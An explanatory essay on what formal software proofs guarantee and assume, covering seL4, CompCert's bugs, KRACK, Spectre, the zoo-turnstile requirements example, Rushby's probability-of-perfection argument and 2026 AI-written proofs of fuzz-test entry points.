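These theorems were about C, but a processor runs machine code, and a compiler can translate a correct program wrongly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, describes an automatic tool that proves the compiled kernel matches the C code, as long as the compiler uses moderate optimisation. Users therefore do not have to trust the compiler or the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program.

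| Theorem | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Memory errors in the kernel, and any response that the specification forbids |
| Integrity | A program changing data that it has no right to change |
| Confidentiality | A program learning data that it has no right to read, through anything the kernel stores |
| Correctness of the binary | Mistakes introduced by the compiler or linker |

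Not every theorem holds on every type of processor or in every configuration, so the seL4 Foundation publishes a list of the verified ones.

The seL4 Foundation also publishes the proofs' assumptions, which concern assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, hardware and DMA (direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor). According to the Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof begins after the kernel has loaded correctly and reached a consistent initial state, which leaves out about 1,200 lines that a kernel programmer would normally count as part of the kernel. The proof also assumes that the code managing the processor's caches is correct and that cache management does not affect the kernel's behaviour. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing, so a program might still get information from how long an operation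 takes.

Paulson notes that engineers test seL4 anyway when they build it into larger systems, and that they do not find bugs in the verified parts. He gives no figures, but the absence of bugs is what we would expect from the theorem.

### When people oversell a proof

Many listeners will take "verified" to mean that nothing can go wrong. June Andronick, who helped verify seL4, warned the kernel's supporters about this. In her talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* she agreed that seL4 was "the most verified microkernel", but said that inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems.

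People have worried about this for a long time. Avra Cohn, who worked on a proof about the VIPER microprocessor, thought that others were overselling it. According to Paulson, she pointed out that nobody had verified the design down to its lowest level, or the initialisation phase at all. More recently, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that the software-testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further defects in the verified code with its own tests.

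Overconfidence can cancel the benefit of a proof. If a proof cuts a program's yearly chance of failure from 10 to 4 per cent, its users' expected loss falls by 60 per cent. If they then entrust it with two and a half times as much, their expected loss returns to its original level. They may still be better off, because they also get more use from the program.

But the objection also applies to tests. People gain confidence from a program that has passed its tests, and a list of passed tests does not show which other inputs would fail. A formal proof at least requires writing down the claim and the assumptions, and someone who doubts seL4 can go through the Foundation's list item by item. A customer who sees only the word "verified" on a product can't do that, so the objection is strongest where sellers leave out the list. It is also strong where a language model wrote the specification and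 nobody checked what it omitted.

### DARPA's helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested partly verified software against real attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme covered several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and an unmanned helicopter made by Boeing.

The engineers divided the helicopter's software into compartments and used seL4 to keep them apart. One compartment ran an unverified Linux system for the camera. The hackers started with control of that compartment and tried to break out and reach the flight controls. The most important property was isolation, which follows from seL4's integrity theorem if the engineers set up the access rights correctly. Teams in the programme also wrote new control code in languages designed to prevent memory errors.

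Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes the hackers' repeated attempts to gain unauthorized control of the flight system, all of which failed. It calls this result unusual because experienced hackers with direct, privileged access to software almost always find a way in.

A failed attack is only a test, and another team, or the same team with more time, might succeed. But the hackers were free to attack anything the proofs assumed, such as the hardware or the way the engineers had configured the compartments. Their failure is therefore some evidence, which the proofs could not provide, that those parts were sound too.

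The design also made a small theorem very useful. Nobody had to prove anything about Linux, which has millions of lines of code, because the kernel limited what Linux could do to the rest of the system. A hacker who controlled the camera compartment could presumably ruin the pictures, but the designers accepted that risk.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

A fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library function, such as one that opens an image. A fuzzer runs the test on millions of generated inputs and reports any that cause a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries.

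A fuzz test contains most of a specification. It defines which code to run, called the entry point, and what counts as a failure, but the fuzzer tries only a sample of the inputs. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned such tests into claims about all inputs up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each claim is that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

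Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, reported proofs of security properties for 239 entry points in the compiled code of 123 libraries. The work took a few weeks. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software"). That is about three times the 200,000 lines for seL4, although a typical proof establishes a much weaker claim.

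The specifications are very partial. An image decoder that returned a black square for every file would meet such a specification, unless the fuzz test also made an assertion about the picture. Some fuzz tests do make assertions about the output. A test might compress some data, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original. Proving that this assertion never fails would prove something about the output as well.

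The work also uncovered bugs that had survived years of testing. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report by the website Interesting Engineering, puts the number of hidden errors in the hundreds and lists several:

- a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory
- a fault in an image decoder that needed an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory to appear
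- a read outside the permitted range that depended on the order of operations on files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files
- a logic error that let a caller get round a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder shows why covering every input matters. Fuzzers favour small inputs because they run faster, so they were unlikely to find a fault that needed a 64 MB input. A program can get round a restriction without crashing, so a no-crash proof would have succeeded despite the logic error, unless the error tripped an assertion. Claude may simply have noticed that error while working on the code.

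The figure of 239 counts only successes. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so the results do not show that Claude could verify any given library. Claude also patched some of the bugs it found and then proved the repaired programs correct, so those proofs do not help anyone still running the old versions. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, which is a reason for caution, but it has invited others to verify the results and is releasing the proofs for targets that needed no changes.

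The proofs cover only programs that are single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time, and statically linked, meaning all their library code is in a single file. The programs run on RISC-V, an open processor design, with a fixed memory budget, and the proofs use a formal model of Linux rather than Linux itself. Most laptops and servers use x86 or ARM processors. A library compiled for x86 has different machine code, so these theorems do not apply to it.

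A week later, Leip (2026) reported progress on that problem in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. His company, Zellic, and its partner V12 had proved a theorem about a Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program from beginning to end, which they believe is the first published proof of its kind. He says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used.

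As verification becomes faster and cheaper, more properties are worth proving. A property that would not justify 20 person-years of work may be worth proving if it takes an afternoon. Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months.

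### Where attackers go next

If a library provably never crashes or misuses memory, an attacker will look for other flaws, most obviously logic bugs, where software breaks a rule it should follow without necessarily crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes two serious ones. One, in macOS, could let a local user take ownership of certain files. The other, in Caliptra's firmware, could let a chip's root of trust, the part its other security checks depend on, run unverified firmware.

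Attackers and defenders can both use language models to find such bugs, and the models are getting better at it. Anthropic's researchers gave models the source code of older versions of programs with 21 known logic bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one by reviewing the code, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of these results, since the newer models could recall most of the bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

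How much a partial proof hinders an attacker depends on how hard the next-easiest attack is. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to exploit a memory error in a program and twelve days to exploit a logic bug. A proof that excludes memory errors delays this attacker by only two days. If the logic bug would take 200 days to exploit, the same proof delays the attacker by 190. The engineers who worked on the helicopter made their proof more effective by using the proved property at a boundary that every attack from the camera compartment had to cross.

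The objection applies only to deliberate attacks, where an attacker blocked by a proof can look for another way in. When a proof rules out an accidental failure, such as a damaged file crashing a hospital's image viewer, no other failure becomes more likely as a result.

Proofs of a few properties also let defenders concentrate on whatever is left unproved. The seL4 Foundation says people can focus manual checks on the assumptions it lists. Paulson makes a similar point about cryptographic protocols such as TLS, which protects web traffic. Proofs about these protocols deal well with intricate replay attacks, in which somebody reuses old messages, but nearly all of these proofs assume that the encryption is perfect. The proofs did not prevent the numerous vulnerabilities in real versions of TLS, but they let implementers spend less time on replay attacks and more on choosing encryption that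 experts consider secure.

A partly verified program can still be vulnerable to attack. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that even verified applications may behave in unexpected ways that let hackers in, because designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using them.

### Bugs found before the proof

Some of the benefit comes before anyone proves anything about the code. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is software for building cloud services that must keep trustworthy records. Several computers hold copies of one log and have to agree on its contents, even when some crash or messages between them are lost. The central safety property is that if one computer has applied an entry at some position in the log, no other computer ever applies a different entry at that position.

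CCF's method for reaching agreement is based on Raft, a well-known published algorithm, with several changes. In Raft, the leading computer updates its record of what another computer has received only after a positive reply, whereas in CCF it updates the record as soon as it sends the message and may have to move the record back if the other computer rejects the message. Messages may also arrive out of order, and a reply does not identify the message it answers. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) found in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that these changes, some of which look small, interacted in complex and subtle ways.

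A full proof of the code was hardly practical, because CCF had 63,000 lines of C++ and developers merged an average of 16 sets of changes every week. The team instead specified the protocol in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its states and the steps between them, and used a model checker to explore the specification. They also recorded what the C++ program did and checked whether the specification allowed that sequence of steps, a method they call trace validation. They built the whole approach into the automatic checks that run whenever somebody changes the code.

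They found six subtle bugs in the design and the implementation before any could affect users. Trace validation checks only recorded runs, so, like testing, it can miss bugs that appear in other runs. But the specification let them recognise a wrong run even when it did not crash. They found the bugs by writing the specification, model checking it and comparing it with recorded runs, so it is unclear how many they would have found by writing alone.

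Another team found a bug even earlier, before there was any code to test. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, began formal verification when its rules for reserve balances existed only as a design document. According to its *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the team found the first bug within a few weeks, while modelling the rules in Rocq and trying to prove that accounts could always pay their fees. The team later proved that the C++ function that performs the reserve-balance check is equivalent to the model.

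Anthropic's experiment with the 21 logic bugs more directly compares the same model's performance on the same code with and without written rules. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 had to work out which rules the program should obey, and it found eight of the bugs by constructing informal correctness proofs. It found all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug violated. With ordinary code review, supplying the rules raised the number from 11 to 20. The rules were a strong hint, though, because the researchers already knew which one each bug had broken, whereas an engineer writing a specification for new software has to guess which rules matter.

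## What a proof assumes about the machine and the world

A program can only receive and send signals, but its users usually care about what happens beyond those signals. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a specification relates to what users want. They had felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood basic issues such as what it means to control an event.

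Their framework uses three kinds of statement, and University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives short definitions. A requirement R describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge W describes the world as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification S also expresses a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly. The three should satisfy

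W, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from those on its left. A verifier can prove that a program meets S, and someone can also prove that W and S together imply R. Neither proof shows that W is true.

### A turnstile at a zoo

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) applied the scheme to a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor puts a coin in the slot and pushes the barrier to a halfway position, from which it turns by itself and moves the visitor into the zoo. A computer receives a signal for each coin and each push, and can send signals that lock or unlock the barrier.

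The main requirement is that entries never exceed coins. Coins and entries need not alternate, since a teacher may pay for a whole class first. The computer cannot enforce this requirement directly, because it receives no signal when somebody enters and cannot make anybody pay. It can only operate the lock, so the designers need facts about the turnstile.

1. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
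2. If unlock and lock signals alternate, starting with an unlock, nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
3. At least 760 milliseconds pass between one push and the next, because a hydraulic damper slows the barrier.

These facts make up W. The specification S requires the software to alternate its signals and to unlock the barrier only when there have been more coins than pushes. If the barrier is unlocked and the number of pushes equals the number of coins, the software must lock it in less than 760 milliseconds. Further rules ensure that visitors who have paid can get in.

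Suppose a push has just used up the last coin. Nobody can push again for at least 760 milliseconds (fact 3), and by then the software has locked the barrier. Nobody can push the locked barrier (fact 2), and the software unlocks it only after another coin. Pushes therefore never exceed coins. Entries never exceed pushes (fact 1), so entries never exceed coins, which is R.

Suppose the damper wears out, so that one push can follow another after 500 milliseconds. A visitor pays and pushes, and the software waits 700 milliseconds before it locks the barrier. S allows this delay, and Jackson and Zave even prefer it, because another coin may arrive in the meantime and make locking unnecessary. Another visitor pushes 500 milliseconds after the first, without paying. Two people get in for one coin, although the proof that the software meets S is still valid.

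Jackson and Zave explain what would refute their facts. Observing two pushes with no entry between them, for instance, would refute Fact 1. They decline to describe what happens when two unlock signals arrive in a row, because they do not know. The mechanism might ignore the second signal, or it might break. S requires lock and unlock signals to alternate so that this never happens.

An assumption about the world can also be false from the start. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so one design releases the brake whenever the engine speeds up, assuming that this happens only when the driver wants to set off. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. If a driver parked on a hill turns on the air conditioner, a controller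 that meets its specification could let the car roll away.

Some assumptions in W are about people, for example that drivers press the accelerator when they want to set off. Van Lamsweerde calls these expectations. Software cannot enforce them, so somebody may have to write procedures for people to follow.

*Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) applies the same scheme to the 1993 crash of Lufthansa flight 2904. An aircraft should allow reverse thrust exactly when it is moving along the runway. In the paper's simplified version, the software allows it exactly when a sensor detects pulses from the wheels. This meets the requirement only if the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway. The aircraft landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, its tyres slid on a film of water, and its braking systems started late. Two people died. The real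 aircraft's rules were more complicated and also depended on the weight on its landing gear, but they too relied on an assumption that failed on a wet runway.

### The layers under a program

W also has to include facts about the computer. A proof about the text of the turnstile's software applies to the running system only if every layer beneath it works as the prover assumed. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply, but that nobody has proved correct. For each layer, the prover relies on both the layer and a formal model of it.

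| Layer | What the formal model describes | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The meaning of the source language and of the processor's instructions | Cases where the language standard is unclear or programmers ignore it |
| Hardware | The effect of each instruction on registers and memory | Caches, timing, overheating |
| Operating system | The result of each request, such as reading a file | Lack of memory, or a crash halfway through writing a file |
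| Unverified glue code | The data that passes into and out of the verified part | Malformed or oversized messages |
| Proof checker | The rules of the logic | Bugs in the checker's own code |

A chip may be faulty, or it may work as its makers intended while the prover's model of it is wrong. Testing the chip against its manual can reveal a fault, but someone has to compare the model with the chip to find an error in the model.

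Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives further examples of such assumptions. Verified code may depend on having enough memory, on nothing else changing its variables, or on an outside service keeping the same response format. These assumptions can become false long after the code is in use, so verifying it once may not be enough. The prover can drop many of them, but each one dropped makes the proof harder. A false assumption does not always cause a bug, because provers sometimes add assumptions only to make a proof easier, and the code would work without them.

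According to Computer Things, bugs in the proof checker are by far the rarest reason that verified code goes wrong, though people outside the field often worry about them most. Users of the proof assistant Rocq have had about one critical bug a year come to light. One let them prove a false statement with a type that had more than 255 constructors, or basic forms. For verified code to go wrong this way, a proof about a useful program would have to exploit such a bug by accident, without anyone noticing anything odd. A more ordinary danger is that most provers let the user declare a statement true without proof, so that work can continue on the rest, and somebody may forget to prove it later.

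### CompCert's bugs

CompCert is a compiler for a large part of the C language. Its developers proved that if CompCert successfully compiles a program that runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source code. Undefined behaviour is anything the C standard gives no meaning to, such as reading past the end of an array.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and end by printing a checksum of their variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers and ran the resulting executables. These should all print the same checksum, so if one printed a different checksum, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. This method misses errors that all the compilers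 share, but nobody has to work out the right answer in advance.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. They also found errors in CompCert, mostly in the front end, which reads the source text and which nobody had verified at the time. They found none in the middle part, which optimises the program, although every other compiler they tested had errors there. After CompCert's developers fixed the reported errors, about six CPU-years of further testing found no more cases of wrong code.

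Eleven years later, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything that CompCert's users have to trust. They covered the official releases and two variants with extra optimisations, and traced the known bugs to their sources.

Two bugs came from the front end's unverified treatment of C. One affected a program with two arrays called t, a global one of three bytes and a local one of four. The program then declared a third array as long as t. The C standard requires the local array's length, four bytes, but CompCert used the global array's length, three.

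Most of the bugs were in CompCert's unverified code for expanding and printing assembly instructions. One variant of the compiler printed "and" where the verified part had chosen "nand", the opposite operation. On four types of processor, a faulty check in the code for copying blocks of memory made CompCert produce wrong machine code without warning. These mistakes went unnoticed because programs seldom use the affected instructions.

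Other bugs were in the formal model of the assembly language. Some instructions overwrite a register as a side effect, and in several cases the model omitted this. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers, so the compiled programs still ran correctly. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that used one of those registers and proved it correct, and CompCert would then have generated wrong code.

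One error concerned the KVX, a processor with a special load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. The formal model treated every address outside a program's own blocks of memory as invalid, but the processor protects memory only in whole pages. A load from just past the end of a block may therefore return any value, not just 0. The developers completed their proofs with the wrong value in the model and later replaced that value.

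Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the verified parts, and none caused by the added axioms or by the tool that turns Rocq definitions into an executable program. Academics have nevertheless worked hard to remove the need to trust the axioms and the tool. Monniaux and Boulmé attribute the bugs they did find to ordinary causes, such as the tedium of writing a separate printing rule for every instruction, and mainly recommend systematic tests.

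They could only sort bugs that somebody had already noticed, and they give no overall count. But random tests like Csmith's run the whole compiler, so they would also have exposed any mistakes in the verified parts that produced wrong code.

The proofs of two verified components may also fail to combine. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the seL4 kernel, on why compiling seL4 with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof. CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's, and Heiser's team could not be certain that the two proofs rested on the same assumptions about what C code means.

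### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found through code review and testing in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In these research systems, several computers share data and must stay consistent despite delayed messages or crashes. Some of the bugs crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to clients.

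| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Glue code between the verified part and the network or files | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocol | 0 |

The glue code receives messages from the network, turns them into values the verified part can use, and saves data to disk. The proofs assumed that it did this correctly. The team then built tests for these assumptions, and the tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

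The team found no protocol bugs, which matters a great deal because these are among the hardest bugs to find by testing. They may appear only when messages arrive in a rare order or a computer crashes at a particular moment. The 11 bugs in glue code may be partly due to the systems being research prototypes, whose unverified parts had probably been used less than those of a commercial product. The team may also have missed some bugs, so the total could be higher than 16.

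### KRACK

A phone that joins a protected Wi-Fi network exchanges four messages with the access point, the device that connects it to the network. This handshake gives both sides a fresh encryption key. In 2005 He, Sundararajan and colleagues published a proof that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens nevertheless broke the encryption with the KRACK attack, which they described in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

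The phone gives each packet a number and encrypts the packet with a stream of bits computed from that number and the key. It must never use the same number twice with the same key, because it would then encrypt two packets with the same stream. An eavesdropper could combine the two encrypted packets so that the stream cancels out, leaving a combination of their original contents. Someone who knows or guesses the contents of one packet could then work out the contents of the other.

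When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key, meaning that it starts using it, and replies with the fourth message. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the fourth message. Many phones and computers then installed the same key again and reset the packet number, so they encrypted new packets with a keystream they had already used.

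As Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out, their attack does not contradict the earlier proof. The attacker never learns the key, and the two sides still know whom they are talking to. But the formal model ended with the agreement on a key and did not cover when a device installs it. Users required that nobody could read their traffic. A secret key is enough for that only if devices never use it twice with the same packet number, an assumption that belonged in W and was false.

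### Spectre

Spectre, described in *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn and colleagues, 2018), exploits speculative execution, which most formal models of processors leave out. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside an array before it reads the value there. The check can take a while, so the processor guesses the outcome and carries on. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, and its registers and memory are as they would have been without the guess.

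But the discarded instructions may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker first supplies many valid positions, so that the processor is trained to predict that the check will succeed, and then supplies one outside the array. The processor reads a secret byte from beyond the array and uses it to choose which part of a second array to load. The attacker then measures how long each part of the second array takes to read. The part already in the cache is the fastest, and its position reveals the byte.

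A typical formal model of an instruction set has registers and memory but no cache or clock. In such a model, a bounds check works, and a prover can correctly show that a program never reads outside an array. The proof is still sound after Spectre, but it cannot rule out an attacker learning a secret through the cache. seL4's confidentiality theorem likewise excludes timing.

Researchers can add caches and speculative execution to the model and prove secrecy again. The new proof would cover leaks through these features, but it would still depend on the model including every effect an attacker can measure.

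### Can a proof apply to a physical machine?

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that people would ever have good reason to believe long proofs about programs. Later critics asked whether even a proof that everybody accepts could apply to a physical computer.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith recalled that in October 1960 an American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was detecting reflections from the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a proof that the software met their specification would not have prevented the alarm.

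Smith argued that people write programs in terms of a model of the world, and that every model leaves out most of what is there. The program then acts on the world itself, including the parts the model left out. Logicians have good theories of how a program relates to a model, but Smith saw no comparable theory of how a model relates to the world. He thought calling a program "correct" hid this gap, because a program can match its specification perfectly while the model behind both is badly wrong.

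James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, went further. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A proof establishes a conclusion about abstract objects, such as an algorithm or an idealised machine.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process.
3. Only experience can show whether a physical process follows the rules of an abstract machine.
4. A proof therefore cannot guarantee what a running program will do.

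Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal, attacking the editors for publishing the article and Fetzer for misdescribing what verifiers do. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, remarks that most people in the field were unmoved because they already knew about the hazards. The logician Jon Barwise replied in 1989 that the dispute was really about how mathematics applies to the world. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about an idealised bridge.

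Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for uses where a failure could kill people, and presented it as a chip with a proof. Avra Cohn first objected that the proof did not cover parts of the design, then argued more generally in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that a hardware proof relates one description of a device to another, not to the device itself.

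A complete proof of the design would still have assumed that every signal in the chip is exactly 0 or 1. Paulson notes that this model leaves out problems caused by gate delays or overheating. Engineers could add these effects, and then more physical detail, down to particle physics, but the result would still be only a model of reality.

Charter Technologies, which was licensed to sell the VIPER chip, sued the Ministry of Defence over its claims about the proof. The company went into liquidation in 1991, so no judge ruled on what "proved" meant.

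Fetzer's conclusion could mean that we can learn nothing about physical machines from a proof or, more weakly, that a proof shows what a machine will do if the machine behaves as the model describes.

The argument supports only the weaker reading. The proof shows that the program divides correctly if the chip follows the model. To conclude that the program divides correctly on this chip, we must also assume that this chip follows the model. That assumption is empirical and may be false, so the conclusion may be false too. The proof still matters, because without it we could accept the whole model and not know whether the program divides correctly.

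The Csmith tests are evidence against the stronger reading. CompCert's theorem is about abstract languages, but the Csmith team ran the compiler on real computers and did not find the optimisation errors that they found in every other compiler they tested. That difference would be a remarkable coincidence if the theorem had no bearing on physical machines.

Smith and Fetzer were right that nobody can prove that a model matches the machine and the world. Checking that requires tests and observation. Paulson says the purpose of testing verified code is to test the model itself. VIPER's promoters went wrong by claiming unconditionally that the microprocessor was correct.

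### How likely is a program to be perfect?

A conditional guarantee is hard to use when a regulator asks for a number. Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole life of a type of aircraft. Rushby turns this into a figure using the example of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If each of ten subsystems can cause a catastrophe in ten ways, each of those 100 failures may occur at most about once in 10^9 hours.

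Random tests that resemble real use can measure failure rates down to about 10^-4. Rushby cites a calculation that demonstrating a rate of 10^-9 might take 114,000 years of testing. Regulators therefore ask for evidence of careful work instead. The guidelines for airborne software at the time listed 65 objectives for the second-highest level of assurance and 66 for the highest, which added a more thorough kind of test. Rushby associates the two levels with failure rates of about 10^-7 and 10^-9, and finds it hard to see how one more objective could make failure a hundred times less likely.

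His solution uses an idea of Bev Littlewood's. A program is perfect if it will never fail, however long people use it. Correctness is relative to a specification, but perfection also requires that the specification asks for the right things. An assessor can be unsure whether a program is perfect and express the doubt as a probability. If F means that the program fails the next time somebody needs it, then

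P(F) = P(F | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(F | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

A perfect program never fails, so the probability of failure is P(F) = P(F | imperfect) × P(imperfect). In the worst case an imperfect program always fails and P(F | imperfect) is 1, so P(F) ≤ P(imperfect). An assessor who thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that a program is imperfect can put its probability of failure at no more than one in 10,000.

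This helps most when a simple program monitors a complicated one. An aircraft, for example, may have a complex autopilot and a small monitor that steps in when the autopilot does something unsafe. Littlewood and Rushby showed that engineers can multiply the autopilot's probability of failure by the monitor's probability of imperfection, because whether the monitor is perfect does not change from one situation to the next. If each probability is 10^-4, the chance that both programs fail together is at most 10^-8. Engineers cannot just multiply the two failure rates, because a situation that makes one program fail may also make the other fail.

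Formal verification then serves as evidence that the monitor is perfect. Rushby suggests how an assessor might divide up the remaining doubt.

| Reason the monitor might be imperfect despite its proof | Suggested probability |
|---|---|
| Someone formalised the requirements, the design or the assumptions wrongly | about 10^-4 |
| The proof left a gap, for example between the verified design and the executable code | about 10^-4 |
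| The verification tool accepted a false theorem | 10^-5 or less |

These add up to about 2.1 × 10^-4, so the combined risk is nearer 2 × 10^-8 than 10^-8. Rushby bases the ranking on personal experience and does not derive the figures from data. The later studies support his view that the verification tool deserves the least worry. They also suggest that gaps may deserve more worry than he gave them, since 11 of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in glue code and most of CompCert's were in unverified code.

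Rushby leaves misunderstood requirements and assumptions out of the calculation, although he says they seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. He considers them a matter for the whole system's safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe. This division of work is reasonable, but a monitor with the wrong requirements is not perfect by his definition, so an assessor who wants a failure rate has to include the probability that the requirements are wrong.

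A false assumption about the world can also make the autopilot and the monitor fail together. If the designers of both assume that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves, both programs may fail on the same wet runway. Rushby mentions that an assessor can set aside a probability C for such common causes. In the worst case, such a cause is certain to make both programs fail, so the assessor adds all of C to the total risk. If C is one in a million, the assessor must estimate the combined risk at one in a million or more, nearly fifty times the figure from the table.

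## How a specification can say the wrong thing, and how to check it

Rushby lists a mistake in formalising the requirements among the reasons a proved monitor might still be imperfect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean mark a bogus proof as checked. But even a checker with no bugs accepts a valid proof of the wrong claim.

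The function withdraw(b, a) computes a bank balance after a withdrawal request, where b is the old balance, a is the amount requested, and neither is negative. If a ≤ b, the function returns b − a. Otherwise it refuses the withdrawal and returns b. Someone specifying this function can go wrong in several ways.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing clause | Requiring only that the result be at least 0, which a function that always returns 0 satisfies |
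| Vacuous claim | Assuming both a ≤ b and a > b, so that every claim about the result holds |
| Wrong formalisation of a right requirement | Wanting "nobody gains money by withdrawing" and writing result ≤ a instead of result ≤ b |
| Wrong requirement | Requiring the function to refuse whenever a > b, although the bank has promised its customers an overdraft |

These categories overlap. Computer Things mentions informal proofs of binary search, a way to find an item in a sorted list. The people who wrote them assumed unlimited integers and forgot that a computer's integers can overflow. We can call that mistake a wrong formalisation or a false assumption about the machine.

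### Missing clauses

Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains aws-c-common, a C library of basic data structures that several of its security libraries rely on. AWS engineers wrote 169 "unit proofs" for the library. Each is a short piece of C that states assumptions, calls one function and asserts what must hold afterwards. A model checker searches inputs up to some size for one that satisfies the assumptions but violates an assertion.

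Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting these proofs to other tools for *Verifying Verified Code* (2021). They found six errors in the specifications, several of them at least two years old. They report no new bugs in the library, although their appendix lists one function that breaks a rule of C.

One of the six was a missing line in a stub, a short specification that engineers often use in place of a called function to keep a proof fast. The AWS stub for deleting an entry from a hash table did not reduce the table's count of entries by one. When the team put the real function back, the count could become negative, which exposed a second fault in the same proved part. The proof's assumptions allowed a table to start with more entries than its count recorded, and the stub had hidden this because it never changed the count.

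Sometimes a whole component has no specification. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One theorem was that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. On its own, this theorem is a very partial specification, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged also satisfy it.

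In April 2026 a programmer used Claude to test the library, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the model would not know the code was verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that 16 fuzzers ran the code more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified Lean code but led to the discovery of two bugs elsewhere.

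One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. The code took a file's size from the archive's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the archive's real size, so a 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The runtime added 24 bytes to each request for memory, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes overflowed to 23 bytes. The program could then read a file into a block far too small for it.

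Both bugs lay outside the proved part, as did most of the bugs in CompCert. A fix for the runtime was already pending when the programmer updated his report. In June, a presentation from Lean (2026) still described the library as proved correct, with a theorem that now lets the caller choose the size limit.

### Vacuous claims

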